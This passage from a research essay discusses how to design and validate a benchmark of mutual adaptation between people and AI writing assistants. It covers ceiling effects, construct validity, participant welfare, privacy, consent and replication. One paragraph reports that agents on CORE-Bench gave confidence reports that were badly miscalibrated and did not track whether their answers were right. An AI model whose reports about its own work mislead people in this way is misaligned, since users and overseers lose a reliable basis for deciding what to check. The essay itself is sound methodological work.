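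The weekly video delays this, since the assistant can't learn about this week's delivery strike from earlier weeks' notes. But the person may end up only relaying what the video says. To check, researchers should also give the AI a transcript of the video and let it write the report alone. Suppose it scores 95 this way, while the pair scores 90 and the AI without the transcript scores 70. The pair's complementarity is 20 points by the usual calculation, but the shops would get better reports by sending the video straight to the AI. The 20 points still mean something, because much of what people know at work isn't written down or recorded, but they depend on the AI not having the information.

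Writing harder tasks, the usual response to a ceiling, gets expensive when people have to attempt them too. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, getting two people to attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that researchers should keep learning from a benchmark after agents have reached its ceiling. Their benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code. On the corrected version, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%. The researchers discovered many of the original version's faults only when agents became this good. These faults included 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut. They also ran a small randomised experiment with 20 papers,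 in which working with an agent more than halved the time people needed.

Time and effort can therefore still distinguish between pairs that all produce excellent reports. But the experiment compared people with and without an agent, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have done as well alone. People also couldn't have relied on the agents' reported confidence to decide what to check. In separate tests, agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

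If the AI alone reaches the ceiling even in weeks with unexpected news, the task no longer needs a pair. The removal test and the planted errors would still be useful, because somebody may have to check the AI's work.

### Does the score measure mutual adaptation?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Many AI benchmarks have weak construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These figures involve some judgement, since agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that had two reviewers.

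Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex phenomenon separately. For mutual adaptation, this means reporting the person's response, the AI's response and the joint term as three results, because a single "co-adaptation score" could rise when only one of them had changed.

They also recommend ruling out unrelated abilities that affect the score. In this design, someone could score higher by learning to type faster or by working out what graders like. The frozen arm controls for this kind of practice. It doesn't control for an assistant that impresses graders by writing more fluently over time without telling the managers anything more. The graders should therefore check specific facts, such as whether the report mentions the strike, before they judge the writing.

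The benchmark should also give the right result in cases where the answer is known. It should report no adaptation by the AI when a person works with a frozen assistant, and none by the user when a scripted user works with an adapting assistant. A harder case is an assistant that receives a different participant's notes every week, so it keeps changing but never in response to the person using it. If the benchmark reports mutual adaptation here, it is counting any change in the AI as a response to the user.

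Statistics can't settle every choice. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that people who agree on a broad aim may still disagree about how to measure it. The managers might welcome shorter reports, while the person writing them thinks they leave out important details. Before the study starts, researchers should ask both groups how they would measure success and publish the scoring rules, so that researchers can't later choose whichever definition gives the better result.

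### Taking a familiar assistant away

The removal test and the follow-up require participants to give up a tool they have used for weeks. This does little harm when the company is fictional, because nobody's job depends on the reports. Researchers should still announce the end date at the start and give participants a readable copy of their notes. Researchers can't stop participants from using another assistant during the four-week gap, so they have to ask about it.

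People can become attached to an AI companion, so a study of companions should end access gradually, check on people afterwards and offer them somebody to talk to. In medicine, removal tests should use recorded or simulated cases, so that no patient is put at risk.

#### Whose notes are they?

The partner swap creates an unusual privacy problem because it gives a stranger one person's assistant, including its notes. The notes should be about sales reports, but over ten weeks people will mention their children or a hospital appointment. Participants should see their notes before the swap and delete anything they want to keep private. Their own assistant must also use the shortened notes in session 9, so that both people test the same assistant.

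People can't know in the first week what they will reveal by the ninth. Instead of a single form at the start, Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend dynamic consent, which lets people revise their choices during a study. Researchers could ask for consent again in sessions 5 and 9, with separate questions about lending the notes and sharing the conversations with other teams. Anyone who refuses either request should be able to stay in the study.

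Mitchell and colleagues also suggest technical protections such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to data before it leaves the person's device. For example, the device might give the true answer to a yes-or-no question three times out of four and the opposite answer otherwise. If 40% of people would truthfully say yes, about 45% of the answers will be yes, and researchers can estimate the original 40% without knowing any individual's true answer. This works well for counting people but poorly for tracking how each person changes, because one person's answers would flip at random from week to week and hide any real change.

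### Sharing the data so that others can check it

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* tested a new measure on five public datasets, without recruiting anyone. The datasets covered 1,074 people and tasks from chess to trip planning. A similar public collection of ten-week trajectories would let other teams test new measures of adaptation in days instead of months.

Full conversations are hard to anonymise because ten weeks of someone's writing can identify them even without a name. A sensible compromise is to publish the tasks, code, scores and model versions, and let other researchers apply for access to the conversations and notes under an agreement. If the model belongs to a company, nobody else can store a copy, so the logs and exact instructions may be all that remains once the company withdraws it.

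*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* ties the strength of a claim to how far others have checked it. At the lowest level, researchers only disclose what they did. At the next level they share their materials, and at the one after that an independent party verifies them. The strongest evidence comes from rerunning the same analysis, analysing the data in another reasonable way or running the study again with new people. The guidelines have not yet been tested in practice, but they cite research showing why these checks matter. When other analysts reanalysed social and behavioural studies, 74% reached the same broad conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original numbers. Effects in repeat studies were typically less than half the original size.

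If a first study reports a joint term of half a standard deviation and the true value is a quarter, a repeat with four independent groups needs 504 people in each, or 2,016 in total. A sample that large is a good reason for several laboratories to agree on one task and protocol and combine their participants.

### From simulation to the workplace

Mitchell and colleagues compare simulations, controlled trials and field studies, and find that each has weaknesses the others can partly make up for. Field studies, for example, show natural behaviour on a large scale, but they can't establish what caused it, and companies hold most of the data.

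Simulated users are a sensible place to start because they can reveal broken tasks, grading errors and ceiling effects within days. Researchers can also use them for the tests with known answers, but not to decide the sample size, since nobody has shown that simulated users adapt as much as real people do.

A laboratory pilot with 40 people would come next, at a cost of up to $8,000. It would show whether people understand the task and find ten sessions bearable, but it would give only rough numbers for planning. If 12 of the 40 left, the true dropout rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 44%. If the two session 9 scores had a correlation of 0.7 among the 28 who stayed, the true correlation could be between about 0.44 and 0.85. The repeated-measures design would then need from 19 to 70 people per arm, so researchers should plan for the higher figure.

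After the main study, a field study could test whether the result holds for people doing their own jobs. A company could randomly switch note-keeping on for some of the employees who agree to take part, and start participants on different dates so that model updates reach them at different stages. Researchers could no longer plant errors, because these could end up in real reports, and they would lose most of their control over the model. They could still compare opening requests, edits and solo drafts between employees with and without note-keeping.

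Researchers could also run short removal tests on practice material at work, but the results would identify employees who can no longer do part of their job without AI. The agreement with the company should therefore keep individual scores from managers. Otherwise employees would have good reason to refuse the test or prepare for it in secret, and the scores would no longer show how ordinary AI use affects their skills.
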